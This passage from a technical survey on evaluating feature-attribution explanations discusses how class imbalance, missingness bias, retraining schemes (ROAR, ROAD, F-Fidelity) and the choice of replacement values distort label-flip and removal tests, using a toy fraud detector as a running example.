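| Y | 60% | 10% | 35% | 12.5% |

The methods tie when one prediction in seven is "fraud", because X's 30-point lead on the fraud cases then offsets Y's 5-point lead on six times as many legitimate ones. Two research groups could test the same methods on the same detector, one with balanced data and the other with a bank's ordinary traffic, and publish opposite rankings without either making a mistake.

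### When masked inputs all land in one class

Sometimes the model assigns every masked input to the same class. Inputs already in that class keep their label and all others flip, so the label-flip rate is one minus that class's share of the original predictions, regardless of how good the explanation is. With two equally common classes the rate is 50 percent, which is why Kuschel and colleagues read the rates near 50 percent in their wearable-sensor study as chance level. If the model originally labels 5 percent of payments "fraud", the rate is 5 percent when every masked payment is labeled "legitimate" and 95 percent when every one is labeled "fraud".

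Something close to this seems to have happened in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI* (Schlegel and Keim, 2023), which tested seven attribution methods with 16 ways of replacing values. Two of its three data sets, FordA and FordB, contain sensor recordings of 500 time points each, which a network classified as normal or abnormal. Schlegel and Keim masked the top 1 percent of time points, then the top 2 percent, and so on up to 75 percent, and counted a flip if the label changed at any stage.

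On FordA's 3,601 recordings, six of the seven methods flipped between 1,743 and 1,746 labels, whichever of nine values replaced the individual time points. On FordB, nearly all of the corresponding counts were 1,777 out of 3,636. These counts are 48.4 and 48.9 percent of the recordings, close to the smaller class's share of 48.7 and 48.8 percent. The simplest explanation is that masking eventually led the network to put almost every recording in the larger class, so the count measured the size of the smaller class. Schlegel and Keim suspected this of their FordB network, which appeared to have learned a narrow pattern for one class and to put everything else in the other.

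Replacing whole stretches of the FordB recordings with zero raised KernelSHAP's count above the ceiling, to 3,472, or 95 percent. But in most of the single-point tests, the six methods tied at a number that had little to do with the methods themselves.

### Missingness bias

Predictions on masked inputs may drift towards one class because the model has lost the evidence for the others, or because it reacts to the mask itself. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, named the second problem missingness bias, a tendency to favor certain classes whichever features are masked.

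Jain and colleagues compared two kinds of image network on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with a thousand classes. One was a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which needs a complete rectangular image, so they removed square patches by blacking them out. As more patches were blacked out, its predictions moved from a roughly even spread over the classes to a few unrelated ones, such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which a photograph covered with black squares slightly resembles. The labels flipped quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the image was gone, the new labels were largely unrelated in meaning to the old ones. Filling the patches with the average colour or with random colours gave similar results, and blurring them reduced this bias without removing it.

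The other network was a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and can process any number of them. Jain and colleagues could therefore remove patches instead of painting over them. The transformer's predictions stayed evenly spread across classes, and it mostly kept its original labels even when large parts of the image were missing.

Jain and colleagues then ran a label-flip test on each network with four sets of LIME-style rankings: the network's own explanations, those of a copy trained from a different random start, those of the other type of network, and random ones. On the ResNet, all four flipped labels at about the same rate. On the transformer, the network's own explanations flipped the most labels, its copy's came second, and the other two flipped few. When the ResNet was retrained on images with half of the patches blacked out, its own explanations flipped more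 labels than the other three sets. The test's failure to separate the rankings on the original ResNet was therefore largely due to how that network handled black patches. LIME also relies on masking, so this problem made its explanations less reliable too. Across eight mask colours, the patches LIME ranked highest for the ResNet overlapped hardly more than random selections would.

The shape of the mask may also contribute. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), removing random square patches reduced a network's accuracy and the spread of its predictions faster than removing the most relevant regions did. This fits Wang and Wang's odd result that random masking beat GradCAM. A random control is fair only if its masks have about the same shape and size as the explanation's.

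Missingness bias can raise or lower a flip rate. ImageNet has so many classes that a drift in predictions toward "maze" changes nearly every label, which makes all explanations look good. In a data set where 95 percent of inputs are healthy or legitimate, all explanations look bad if predictions drift toward the majority class, because almost no labels change.

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a vision transformer trained on brain scans. It correctly predicted a tumor from a complete scan and from one that showed only part of the relevant region. When they blacked out irrelevant regions and left the tumor fully visible, the label changed to "healthy". Across many scans, masking shifted predictions towards "healthy" even when the masks avoided the central patches, where tumors are most likely to be. In a label-flip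 test, an explanation that named those irrelevant regions would get credit for the flip.

Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If *r*꜀ is the share of complete inputs that the model puts in class *c*, and *q*꜀ is the share after random masking, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,r) = \sum_c q_c \log\frac{q_c}{r_c}$$

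The value is zero when masking leaves the class frequencies unchanged, and it grows the more masking changes them. Jain and colleagues had instead tracked the entropy of the class frequencies, which falls as predictions become concentrated in a few classes.

The KL measure also depends on the class mix. If the model labels every payment "legitimate" after masking, the measure is 0.69 when half of the original labels were "fraud" but only 0.05 when 5 percent were. A complete collapse into the majority class can therefore look like a mild bias. With the same 5 percent mix, the measure is 3.0 if the model labels every payment "fraud" after masking. Flips in opposite directions cancel out, so the measure can be zero even when many labels change.

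A positive value doesn't prove that anything is wrong with the model either. Suppose each of the fraud detector's features has a 50 percent chance of being replaced by zero, and half of the payments start out labeled "fraud". Half of those payments then have *a* replaced by zero, so the share of "fraud" labels falls from 50 to 25 percent, and the KL divergence is 0.13. The detector is still following its formula, which classifies any payment with *a* = 0 as legitimate.

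### Class gaps without class imbalance

The class mix matters much more when *F*₁ and *F*₀ differ, and they often do, according to *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts from a comparison by Schlegel and Keim. According to its summary of that comparison, at most about 60 percent of samples changed label on most data sets. The published counts fit this summary for FordA, where the highest was 2,088 flips, or 58 percent, but not for the other two data sets. FordB reached 95 percent, and ElectricDevices, which has seven classes, reached 8,906 flips out of 8,926.

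Baer and colleagues suspected that the samples that never flipped belonged mainly to particular classes. They trained two network designs, ResNet and InceptionTime, on each of FordA, FordB, ElectricDevices and Wafer, another two-class collection of time series. They then explained the predictions with five methods: plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, GradientSHAP and feature occlusion, which masks parts of the input in turn and records how the output changes.

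To test the explanations, they replaced time points in six ways: with zero, the average of the preceding stretch, normally distributed noise, uniform noise, the negated value, or the series' maximum minus the value. They also tried nine constants from −2 to 2. In each run they masked 2 percent of the series at a time until half was masked, then computed the degradation score from the two masking orders. The score measures changes in probability instead of label flips, but it has the same averaging problem.

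On average, feature occlusion, integrated gradients and GradientSHAP did best among the explanation methods, and zero and the local average were often the most effective replacements. But the scores differed by class. In the case Baer and colleagues examine most closely, InceptionTime on FordB with the local average as the replacement, those three methods scored well on class 1 and close to zero on class 0. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad had mostly negative scores on class 1 and also scored near zero on class 0, because masking had little effect on class 0 whichever method chose the time points.

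To include such gaps in the result, they subtract a penalty from the average score:

$$DS_c = \overline{DS} - \alpha\,\Delta, \qquad \Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|\overline{DS}_1-\overline{DS}_0\big|$$

They set *α* to 1. With two classes of equal size, the adjusted score is then just the score of the weaker class, since half the sum of two numbers minus half their difference is the smaller number. This makes it possible to work out both class scores from the published averages. For feature occlusion, they are approximately:

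| Data set and network | Replacement | Average | Weaker class | Stronger class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA, InceptionTime | zero | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.411 |
| FordB, InceptionTime | zero | 0.103 | 0.015 | 0.191 |
| Wafer, ResNet | local average | 0.329 | 0.038 | 0.620 |

In all three cases, nearly the whole average comes from one class. The replacements with the best averages often had the largest gaps. ElectricDevices seemed less affected, as feature occlusion on InceptionTime fell only from 0.290 to 0.229. But Baer and colleagues warn that averaging over pairs of seven classes may hide a gap. For example, if six classes scored 0.6 and the seventh scored zero, the adjusted score would still be 0.43.

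Class imbalance can't have caused the gaps on FordA and FordB. The classes split about 51 to 49 in the training data, and Baer and colleagues drew 300 test samples from each class. They suggest that the networks learned to associate certain values with certain classes, so a replacement value can strengthen the original prediction instead of weakening it. Their experiment with constants partly supports this, since 0.5 often gave the best adjusted scores on both Ford data sets, while negative constants mostly gave negative scores. But no constant raised the adjusted score above 0.010 on FordA or 0.039 on FordB, so a poor choice of value can't be the whole reason. Schlegel and Keim suspected that a network may recognize one class by a pattern and assign everything else to the other. Such a network would produce the same gap for almost any value that destroys the pattern.

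### Imbalance in the test set, the training data and the predictions

The *p* in the formula is the share of inputs predicted positive, which may differ from the share that are actually positive. Suppose half of a test set is fraud, and a detector catches 60 percent of the fraud with no false alarms. Only 30 percent of its predictions are then "fraud". If, as before, a correct explanation flips all of those predictions and no others, it scores 30 percent. A tester who wants to weight the two classes equally has to group the inputs by predicted label.

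Imbalance in the training data changes the model itself, and choosing different test inputs can't undo that. When fraud is rare in training, "legitimate" is usually the best guess for a payment with little evidence either way. A model that has learned this tends to predict "legitimate" as features are removed, which raises *F*₁ and keeps *F*₀ low.

Class imbalance in the training data also affects the explanations. In *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets*, Vascotto, Blasone and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognize frost in Polish weather data, where 99 percent of the records were frost-free. Adding random noise to the inputs disturbed the explanations of frost predictions more than those of frost-free predictions, and they recommend evaluating the rare class separately. Imbalance can also make the ranking of features vary more between training runs. In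 *The Attribution Impossibility*, the number of feature pairs with an unstable order rose from 7 of 20 to all 20 as the class ratio went from 1:1 to 1:5.

### Separate rates, separate controls and several replacement values

The simplest remedy is to report *F*₁ and *F*₀ separately. Readers can then compute the overall rate for any class mix, and the disagreement about X and Y disappears because both groups would publish the same four numbers. If a single figure is needed, the class-balanced rate (*F*₁ + *F*₀)/2 doesn't change with *p*, but weighting the classes equally is still a choice. A bank that only has to justify blocked payments may care only about *F*₁, in which case X is the better method at any class mix.

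Averaging a score over all inputs causes a similar problem in research on individual neurons, where an explanation describes the inputs that activate a neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) found that scoring metrics failed simple sanity checks mainly because they handled rare concepts poorly. Plain accuracy failed these checks, while metrics designed for imbalanced data passed.

Measuring a separate flip rate for each class requires enough cases in each class. Among 1,000 payments with 5 percent labelled "fraud", only 50 contribute to *F*₁. If the true rate is 60 percent, the measured rate can easily be off by 14 points. Adding fraud cases to the test set makes the measurement more precise without distorting *F*₁, provided they resemble the ones already there.

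Each class also needs its own random control. When the tester masks the fraud detector's features with zeros, *F*₀ is zero for both the top feature and a random one. This would look like a failure of the explanation without the control, which shows at least that the explanation did no worse than chance. Masking every feature would confirm that no explanation could have done better.

Masking with zeros can't test the legitimate cases, so the tester needs another replacement value, and 1 works for this detector. A legitimate payment has *a* = 0, and changing that to 1 adds 3 to the score and always turns it into "fraud". Changing *b* or *c* to 1 never does, because together they add only 1.5 to a starting score of −2. For an explanation that ranks *a* first, *F*₀ is now 100 percent, but *F*₁ drops to zero because *a* is already 1 in every fraud case. The tester therefore needs both replacement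 values to test both classes. Baer and colleagues similarly recommend trying several replacements on each input, chosen to push the prediction towards different classes.

The explanation has to use the same baseline as the test. For a payment with *a* = *b* = *c* = 0, SHAP with the training averages used earlier as its baseline gives *b* the largest share of the credit for "legitimate", because an average payment is much more likely to be online than to come from a new country. Masking *b* with 1 doesn't change the label, so the explanation fails the test even though it is correct for its own baseline. An explanation that compares the payment with one in which all features are 1 ranks *a* first and passes.

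With real models, nobody knows in advance which replacement values will work, and results from different values can be hard to reconcile. On FordA, Schlegel and Keim found that feature occlusion flipped the most labels (2,029) when zeros replaced individual points. When unusually low values replaced whole stretches, feature occlusion flipped the fewest (1,639) and plain gradients flipped the most (2,088). They advise against choosing an explanation method based on a single replacement strategy. Reporting all of the results is more honest than reporting only the best one, though it may leave no clear winner.

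### Penalizing the class gap

The penalty proposed by Baer and colleagues needs no extra model runs, and they note that it can be applied to any metric. On balanced data, it lowers the flip rates to 5 percent for X and 10 percent for Y, so Y ranks higher, although X led by 12.5 points before the adjustment. The penalty must be subtracted from the class-balanced average. Subtracting it from the overall rate at 5 percent fraud gives −33 percent for X and −12.5 percent for Y, which are meaningless as flip rates.

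A more serious problem is that the penalty treats every gap as a fault. On balanced data with zero as the replacement value, the correct explanation of the fraud detector averages 50 percent and has a penalty of 50 points, while random explanations average 16.7 percent and have a penalty of 16.7 points. Both adjusted scores are zero, because the class that masking can't flip determines them, so the adjusted score can't distinguish a perfect explanation from a random one. The penalty is useful as a warning that one class accounts for most of an average, but it is a poor basis for ranking explanation methods unless the tester has checked that masking can change the labels of both classes.

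### Correcting the model's output

Sridhar and colleagues try to remove missingness bias from the model's answers. Their method, MCal, leaves the model untouched and adds a small correction after it. If *z* is the list of scores that the model gives to its *m* classes, the corrected scores are

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

where *W* is an *m* × *m* matrix and *b* is a list of *m* numbers (unrelated to the fraud detector's *b*). To find them, they mask random features of many inputs and adjust *W* and *b* until the corrected answer on each masked input matches the model's label for the complete one as closely as possible. This fitting problem is convex, meaning that it has no false optima to get stuck in, and the runs they timed took no more than five seconds. They recommend fitting a separate correction for each masking level, such as 10 or 20 percent of features, because the bias varies with the amount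 of masking.

MCal was tested on eight medical data sets: three of images, two of exam questions and three of tables. It often reduced the KL divergence further than retraining the model on masked inputs did. On one of the tabular data sets, MCal cut the divergence from 0.10 to 0.00002, while retraining left it between 0.005 and 0.007 on all three. Retraining did best on the brain scans, and it usually also beat MCal when a single correction had to cover every masking level. Accuracy on complete inputs did not fall. Models with built-in support for missing values were not a safe alternative, because that feature made the bias worse on two of the tabular data sets.

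*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) describes a related method that corrects only the model's confidence. It divides all of an input's class scores by the same positive number, which depends on how much of the input is masked. This can make the probabilities on masked inputs more accurate, which helps measures such as comprehensiveness. But it never changes a label or a flip count, because the highest score stays highest. MCal can change labels because it can raise the score of one class relative to another.

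It is less certain whether MCal makes a label-flip test more valid. On the brain scans, LIME and SHAP had better sufficiency scores with the corrected model than with the original. However, Sridhar and colleagues fit the correction to preserve the original label under masking, so the probability should fall less when only the top features remain, even if the ranking is no better. A more convincing test would compare real explanations with random ones on the same corrected model, as Jain and colleagues did with their retrained ResNet.

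The correction can also hide real effects. Suppose it moved the fraud detector's threshold from 0 to −1 for masked payments. The example payment with *a* masked has a score of −0.5, so it would keep the label "fraud", and the test would miss that *a* decides the case. Sridhar and colleagues report a smaller fall in probability after masking the top features as a gain in the model's robustness, but the same change lowers the explanation's score in a removal test.

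MCal does not remove the ceiling either when classes are imbalanced. If every feature is masked, all payments look identical and must get the same label. With 5 percent fraud, the best-fitting correction gives "fraud" a probability of 5 percent, so every label is "legitimate" and the flip rate is 5 percent again. MCal also requires the model's class scores, which some commercial providers don't release, and its matrix *W* can overfit when there are many classes.

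### Whether a class gap is real

None of these remedies establishes why the classes differ. The explanations may really be worse for one class, the replacement value may resemble that class, or the model may predict that class by default when it detects no evidence for the other. The fraud detector is a case of the last kind. Its gap changes direction when the replacement value goes from 0 to 1, although the explanation is correct both times. Such a reversal reflects the masking more than the explanation. A real difference in quality is more likely if the gap persists across several quite different replacement values and the random controls flip a fair number of labels in both classes.

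In a follow-up on artificial data, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), Baer and colleagues found that attribution quality differed between classes even when they measured it against the known location of the relevant signal. However, the removal test often favored the opposite class.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, found similar gaps between groups of people. They fitted simple surrogate models to classifiers that predicted income, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They then checked how often the surrogate and classifier agreed for each sex or race. This agreement measures the surrogate's fit and doesn't require masking the test inputs. The fit differed by up to 7 percent between groups, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21 percent below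 average. Giving the groups equal weight when fitting the surrogates narrowed the gaps in some settings but did not close them.

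## Retraining and replacement experiments: separating lost information from unfamiliar inputs

A label-flip test treats a changed label as a sign that the model lost evidence, but masked inputs are often out-of-distribution, so the mask itself may have caused the change. If a network drops the label "dog" once a black square covers the animal's ear, the network may have relied on the ear, or the square may have disrupted the prediction, and the test counts a flip in both cases. The disruption is called missingness bias when it favors certain classes, but disruption that favors no class can also cause flips.

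A random control removes only part of this problem, because scattered and compact masks can disrupt a model's predictions to different degrees. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, add that a model's output on unfamiliar inputs depends partly on chance factors such as its random starting weights. Readers of an explanation, however, expect it to show what the model learned from its training data.

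Some researchers adapt the model so that masked inputs are no longer unfamiliar to it, while others keep the model unchanged and look for a better replacement value.

### Retraining on masked data

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

1. Explain the original network's predictions on all training and test inputs.
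2. In every input, mask the same share of features, starting with the highest attributions.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the masked training data, and measure its accuracy on the masked test data.
4. Repeat with larger shares, and with randomly chosen features as a control.

The new network has trained on masked inputs, so they are no longer unfamiliar to it. If its accuracy falls further than with random masking, the explanation identified features that carry information. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each method and masking level because results vary between training runs. At that rate, comparing ten methods at five levels takes 250 training runs.

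They tested the idea on artificial data in which they knew the informative features. When a ranking wrongly put those features last, accuracy after retraining stayed level until 75 percent of the features had been removed and the test began removing the informative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell earlier, so the wrong ranking looked better than it was.

On real images, many popular explanation methods did no better under ROAR than random rankings. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a ROAR test on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs. With rankings from integrated gradients and two other methods, accuracy did not drop until 70 percent of the pixels were removed.

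Such a result doesn't prove that the explanations were wrong. Suppose again that every payment from a new country is also in a foreign currency, and that the fraud detector uses only the country. A correct explanation leads the tester to mask the country, the new model learns to use the currency instead, and accuracy stays the same. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when features are fully redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. *GANMEX* (2020), which introduced a method for choosing baselines, concludes more generally that ROAR mostly indicates how well an explanation finds the key features of the data set, because the test measures a series of new models. Sarpong and Commey still count ROAR among the more defensible tests of fidelity because it controls for unfamiliar inputs, but they note that the computation it requires has confined it to small experiments.

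### When the mask reveals the class

Retraining also creates a new problem, because the new network can learn from the masks themselves. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) mentions that the positions of missing pixels are an extra clue. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) illustrate the consequences with a task in which a network must classify whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation highlights the object, so the tester masks the left side of some pictures and the right side of others. The new network can then infer the answer from the position of the mask, so its accuracy stays high and the good explanation gets a bad score.

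Rong and colleagues analyze this with mutual information, written *I*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If *C* is the class, *M* the mask and *x′* the masked input after the tester has filled the gaps, then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the surviving features, which is what the test should measure. The second is what the mask alone reveals about the class. The third offsets the second, but it is zero if the filled input shows exactly where the mask was, as it does when the tester fills missing pixels with a reserved value. Everything the mask reveals then counts towards the result.

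The fraud detector shows how much damage this can do. Suppose its labels are all correct and, as before, 10 percent of payments come from a new country, 80 percent are online and 10 percent happen at night, independently of one another. In every payment, the tester sets the feature that adds most to the fraud score to zero. This feature is always *a* in fraudulent payments and *b* in legitimate online payments. After masking, only fraudulent payments have *b* = 1, so a new model can learn that online payments are fraudulent.

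| Feature masked in every payment | Accuracy without retraining | Best accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Top feature of a correct explanation | 90% | 98% |
| One random feature | 96.7% | 96.7% |

Lower accuracy is supposed to mean a better explanation. The test without retraining ranks the correct explanation ahead of the random one, and retraining reverses the order.

Rong and colleagues' alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), estimates each missing pixel from its neighbors and adds noise, so that the filled picture reveals little about which pixels were masked. Retraining hardly changed the results with this replacement, so they dropped it, which cut computation by up to 99 percent. ROAD also ranked integrated gradients and two smoothed versions of it in the same order whether the most or the least relevant pixels were removed first. Under the earlier procedure, the ranking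 had depended on the order of removal.

Consistent rankings can still share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that the blurriness of an attribution map biases both its ROAR and ROAD scores. An experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* also suggests such a bias. Two methods with smooth maps did slightly better under ROAR than the paper's own method, and smoothing that method's maps closed the gap. A likely reason is that neighboring pixels carry much the same information, so removing isolated pixels loses less of it than removing the whole regions that a smooth map highlights.

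### Why good methods lost to random removal

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) offers another reason for ROAR's poor results. It compares plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on three small image collections, with 90 percent of the features removed. As in the original ROAR study, networks retrained after removal guided by these methods were more accurate than networks retrained after random removal.

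Cai and colleagues blame what they call the sign issue. ROAR removes features in order from highest attribution to lowest, so it removes those with large negative attributions last. These features can still be informative. Suppose a network gives a picture scores of 1 for "kite" and −1 for "crane" without a certain patch, and 2 and 1 with it. The patch raises both scores, but it raises the one for "crane" more, so the probability of "kite" falls from 0.88 to 0.73. The patch therefore gets a negative attribution for "kite", although it may show part of the kite. After ROAR has removed the features with positive attributions, a new network can learn to recognize kites from such patches.

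One remedy is to rank features by the size of their attributions and ignore the sign. In the example Cai and colleagues illustrate, this lowered accuracy to 6 percent below the random control. They prefer to keep the top features, remove the rest and retrain. High accuracy then indicates a good explanation, and redundant features do less harm because the explanation no longer has to include all of them. Under this test, integrated gradients scored higher than the other two methods on all three collections.

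The reversed test, which keeps only the top feature of each payment, also works for a correct explanation of the fraud detector. A retrained model reaches 100 percent accuracy, compared with 93.3 percent when a random feature is kept. But keeping features can also reveal the class. A false explanation that ranks *b* first for every fraud case and *c* first for every legitimate payment would score 98 percent, because *b* = 1 would then remain only in fraud cases.

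Cai and colleagues also replace full retraining with fine-tuning, which means continuing the training of the existing network for a short time. Their cheapest version adjusts only the last layer, using 10 percent of the data and 10 percent of the training rounds, and is about 100 times faster. It also stays closer to the original model, because the layers that extract features from the image don't change. They ran it on ImageNet in both directions, keeping the top features and removing them, and measured the area between the two accuracy curves. A larger area is better:

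| Explanation method | ResNet-50 | SwinT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 2.8 | −5.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 21.5 | 3.3 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 30.1 | 30.1 |

Integrated gradients did well on the convolutional network but barely beat random rankings on SwinT, a transformer. Cai and colleagues suggest that the gradients along its straight path may be nearly flat for long stretches or cancel out. For the function (*x*₁ − *x*₂)², for example, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives both inputs an attribution of zero, although changing either alone would change the output.

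This argument is somewhat circular. Cai and colleagues trust the new test partly because it ranks integrated gradients first, as theory led them to expect. When integrated gradients fails on SwinT, they blame the method rather than the test. The comparison also favors integrated gradients because the method and the test use the same baseline. They reasonably argue that an attribution only has meaning relative to its baseline, but the shared baseline makes it less informative that integrated gradients ranks above two methods without one.

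### Fine-tuning once on random masks

If the masks used for fine-tuning have nothing to do with any explanation, they can't reveal the class, and one adapted model can serve to compare all the methods. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025), in *F-Fidelity*, fine-tune the model on inputs with random features missing, up to a share *β* of the whole input. They then mask a random part of the top *s* features instead of all of them, and never mask more than the model met during fine-tuning. For an input with *d* features, the share of the top features that they mask is

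$$\alpha = \min\!\left(\alpha_{\text{orig}},\ \frac{\beta d}{s}\right)$$

Suppose an explanation marks 300 words of a 1,000-word text as important, and the tester wants to mask half of them. If fine-tuning removed at most 10 percent of any text, the test can mask only 100 words, so it masks 100 of the 300 instead of 150. The score is the average fall in accuracy over such random maskings. A companion score masks the unimportant words in the same way.

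Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity by adding increasing amounts of random error to an explanation method's output. A good measure should rank the output lower as the error increases. On images, time series and text, F-Fidelity recovered this order better than earlier measures, including ROAR. Ordinary removal tests sometimes rated completely random explanations above ones that matched the known reasons.

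The check is useful but easier than the comparisons researchers usually want to make. A measure that correctly ranks increasingly noisy copies of one method may not fairly compare two methods when one marks scattered pixels and the other a compact region. F-Fidelity limits how much of the input is missing, but the shape of the gaps can still differ from the shapes seen in fine-tuning.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, blank out only one patch of a test image at a time, so that the altered images exactly match the kind used in fine-tuning. They divide each image into 16 patches and fine-tune the network with one random patch blanked out in half of the training images. They then blank out each patch of a test image in turn, record how far the score of the correct class falls, and compare the patches' ranking by this fall with their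 ranking by attribution.

Their figures give a rough idea of how much of the accuracy lost by removing patches is due to unfamiliar inputs. With the most damaging patch missing from each image, an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.1 to 41.9 percent accuracy, a loss of 34 points. The network fine-tuned on images with blank patches fell from 76.9 to 54.0 percent, a loss of 23 points. Fine-tuning therefore removed about a third of the original loss. Some of that third may not have been due to unfamiliar inputs, since fine-tuning could also have trained the network to use other parts of the image.

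Hesse and colleagues checked for such changes. On average, the probability of the correct class differed by 0.049 between the original and fine-tuned ResNet-50, compared with 0.133 between the ResNet-50 and VGG-16, another standard network. The attribution maps and the images that most activated particular channels were also similar before and after fine-tuning. These checks make large changes unlikely, although two models can have similar outputs for different reasons.

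The rankings of explanation methods with and without fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.89, so addressing the objection about unfamiliar inputs did not overturn the whole ranking. Among methods that work on any network of this kind, however, fine-tuning moved the lead from heat-map methods such as GradCAM to a version of integrated gradients. The choice of replacement hardly mattered after fine-tuning, as rankings based on blank, random and blurred patches had correlations of at least 0.96 with one another or with the standard version.

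Tests designed to handle unfamiliar inputs still disagree. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Cai and colleagues found that smoothing improved integrated gradients, while Hesse and colleagues found that it made the method worse. One test removes up to 90 percent of the pixels and the other removes a single patch, so they may measure different properties of an attribution.

### Changing only the replacement

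Other experiments keep the model and the explanations fixed and vary only what replaces the removed parts of the input. *Back to the Baseline* tested more than 15 explanation methods on a ResNet-50 with 11 kinds of replacement, including constant values, noise, local averages and shuffled pixels. It used two standard scores, deletion and insertion. Deletion starts with the full image and replaces the most important pixels first. Insertion starts with an image made entirely of the replacement and restores the most important pixels first.

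The deletion rankings changed greatly with the replacement, and the paper proves that this can happen even with a linear model. Zeroing a feature changes the score by its weight times its value, so the best ranking uses both, as integrated gradients does. Adding random noise to a feature changes the score by its weight times the noise, so the best ranking uses only the weights, as plain gradients do. For example, zeroing a feature with weight 3 and value 0.1 changes the score by 0.3, while zeroing a feature with weight 1 and value 1 changes it by 1. Adding noise that averages 0.5 changes the score by 1.5 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second, which reverses their order.

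Insertion rankings were more stable, but this is troubling because the stability arose from methods' getting 80 percent of their insertion score while the images were still far from anything in the training data. The deletion score didn't have this problem, because most of it came from images that were still fairly normal.

None of the common replacements both removed information well and kept the images familiar to the network. The replacements that lowered the network's class scores most also produced the strangest images. Most of them were also not neutral, because the network confidently assigned a class even to an image made up entirely of the replacement. The paper proposes searching, for each model, for a replacement image that brings the features in the last hidden layer to zero. This improved the trade-off but did not remove it.

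Drichel and Meyer (2023), in *False Sense of Security*, faced a similar choice with text. Some malware contacts its operator through domain names that a program generates. Their classifier reads a domain name and decides which of 106 such programs generated it, or whether it is harmless. They removed the one to ten top-ranked characters in two ways. Deleting the characters shortens the name, and the classifier had learned to use length. Replacing them with the padding symbol preserves the length but puts the symbol in positions where it never appeared in training.

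| Explanation method | Characters deleted | Characters padded |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.128 (1st) | 0.259 (7th) |
| Deep Taylor | 0.131 (2nd) | 0.303 (12th) |
| B-cos | 0.133 (3rd) | 0.200 (1st) |

The numbers are average remaining scores for the original class, so lower is better, and the ranks are out of 20 methods. B-cos requires a modified network, so its result partly reflects a different model. Even among methods that explain the same network, integrated gradients was best with deletion but not with padding. Drichel and Meyer carried the winners of both versions into the next stage of their study, where they looked for unwanted shortcuts in the classifier, and did not declare either version correct.

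### Replacement text for language models

Deleting words from a sentence leaves broken text, which language models rarely see in training. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) measured how much this matters by comparing deletion with replacement, using text from other examples in the same data set but excluding words that give away the label. With replacement, the text is still disjointed, but the input keeps its length and consists of ordinary words.

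ICE keeps the 20 percent of words with the highest attributions, removes or replaces the others, and measures how much of the original prediction remains. It repeats this with 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the share of random selections that the explanation beats, so 50 percent is chance. Basu and Chakraborty applied the test to attention and gradient explanations of seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

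The largest gap between deletion and replacement text, 44 points, occurred when Llama 3.2 had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its attention explanation had a win rate of 86.4 percent with deletion and 42.6 percent with replacement, so a tester who used only deletion would have called it very good, and one who used only replacement would have called it worse than random. The gradient explanation for the same model and task had a win rate of about 83 percent with both methods. On long film reviews, win rates were mostly higher with replacement instead. Attention for Llama 3.2, for example, rose from 71.3 percent with deletion to 91.8 percent with replacement.

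Most gaps were much smaller. Across the 21 combinations of model and short-text data set that Basu and Chakraborty tested with attention, the median gap was 1.7 points and the mean was 4.6. But both versions of the test used random controls, so the large gaps show that these controls don't cancel all the effects of unfamiliar text.

Basu and Chakraborty also report that 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and explanation method scored worse than random with deletion. Two of the 18 had win rates below 40 percent, and the other 16 were between 40 and 50 percent, which the paper's color scale labels as random. For those 16, it is safer to conclude that the explanation did not beat chance than that it was systematically wrong.

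In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) blank out the 10 percent of words that an explanation ranks highest. A second language model then fills the gaps with fluent text to try to change the label given by the model being explained. If the label doesn't change, they blank out another 10 percent, up to half the text. With a better explanation, fewer words should have to be replaced before the label changes.

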